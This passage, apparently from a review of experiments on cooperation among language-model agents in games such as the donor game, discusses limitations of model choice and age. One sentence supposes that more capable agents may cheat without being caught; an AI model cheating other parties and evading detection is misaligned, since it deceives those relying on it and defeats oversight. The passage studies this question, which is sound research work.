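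The models are another limitation. Tonini and Galke used small models that anyone can download, and Willis and colleagues used the smaller, cheaper versions of three companies' models. Most of the larger models in the other experiments date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. More capable agents might be better at making agreements and detecting cheats, but also at cheating without being caught, and the results give little basis for predicting which effect would be stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o came out within two months of each other, but cooperation among their agents moved in opposite directions in the same donor game, so neither is a good guide to models released two years later.
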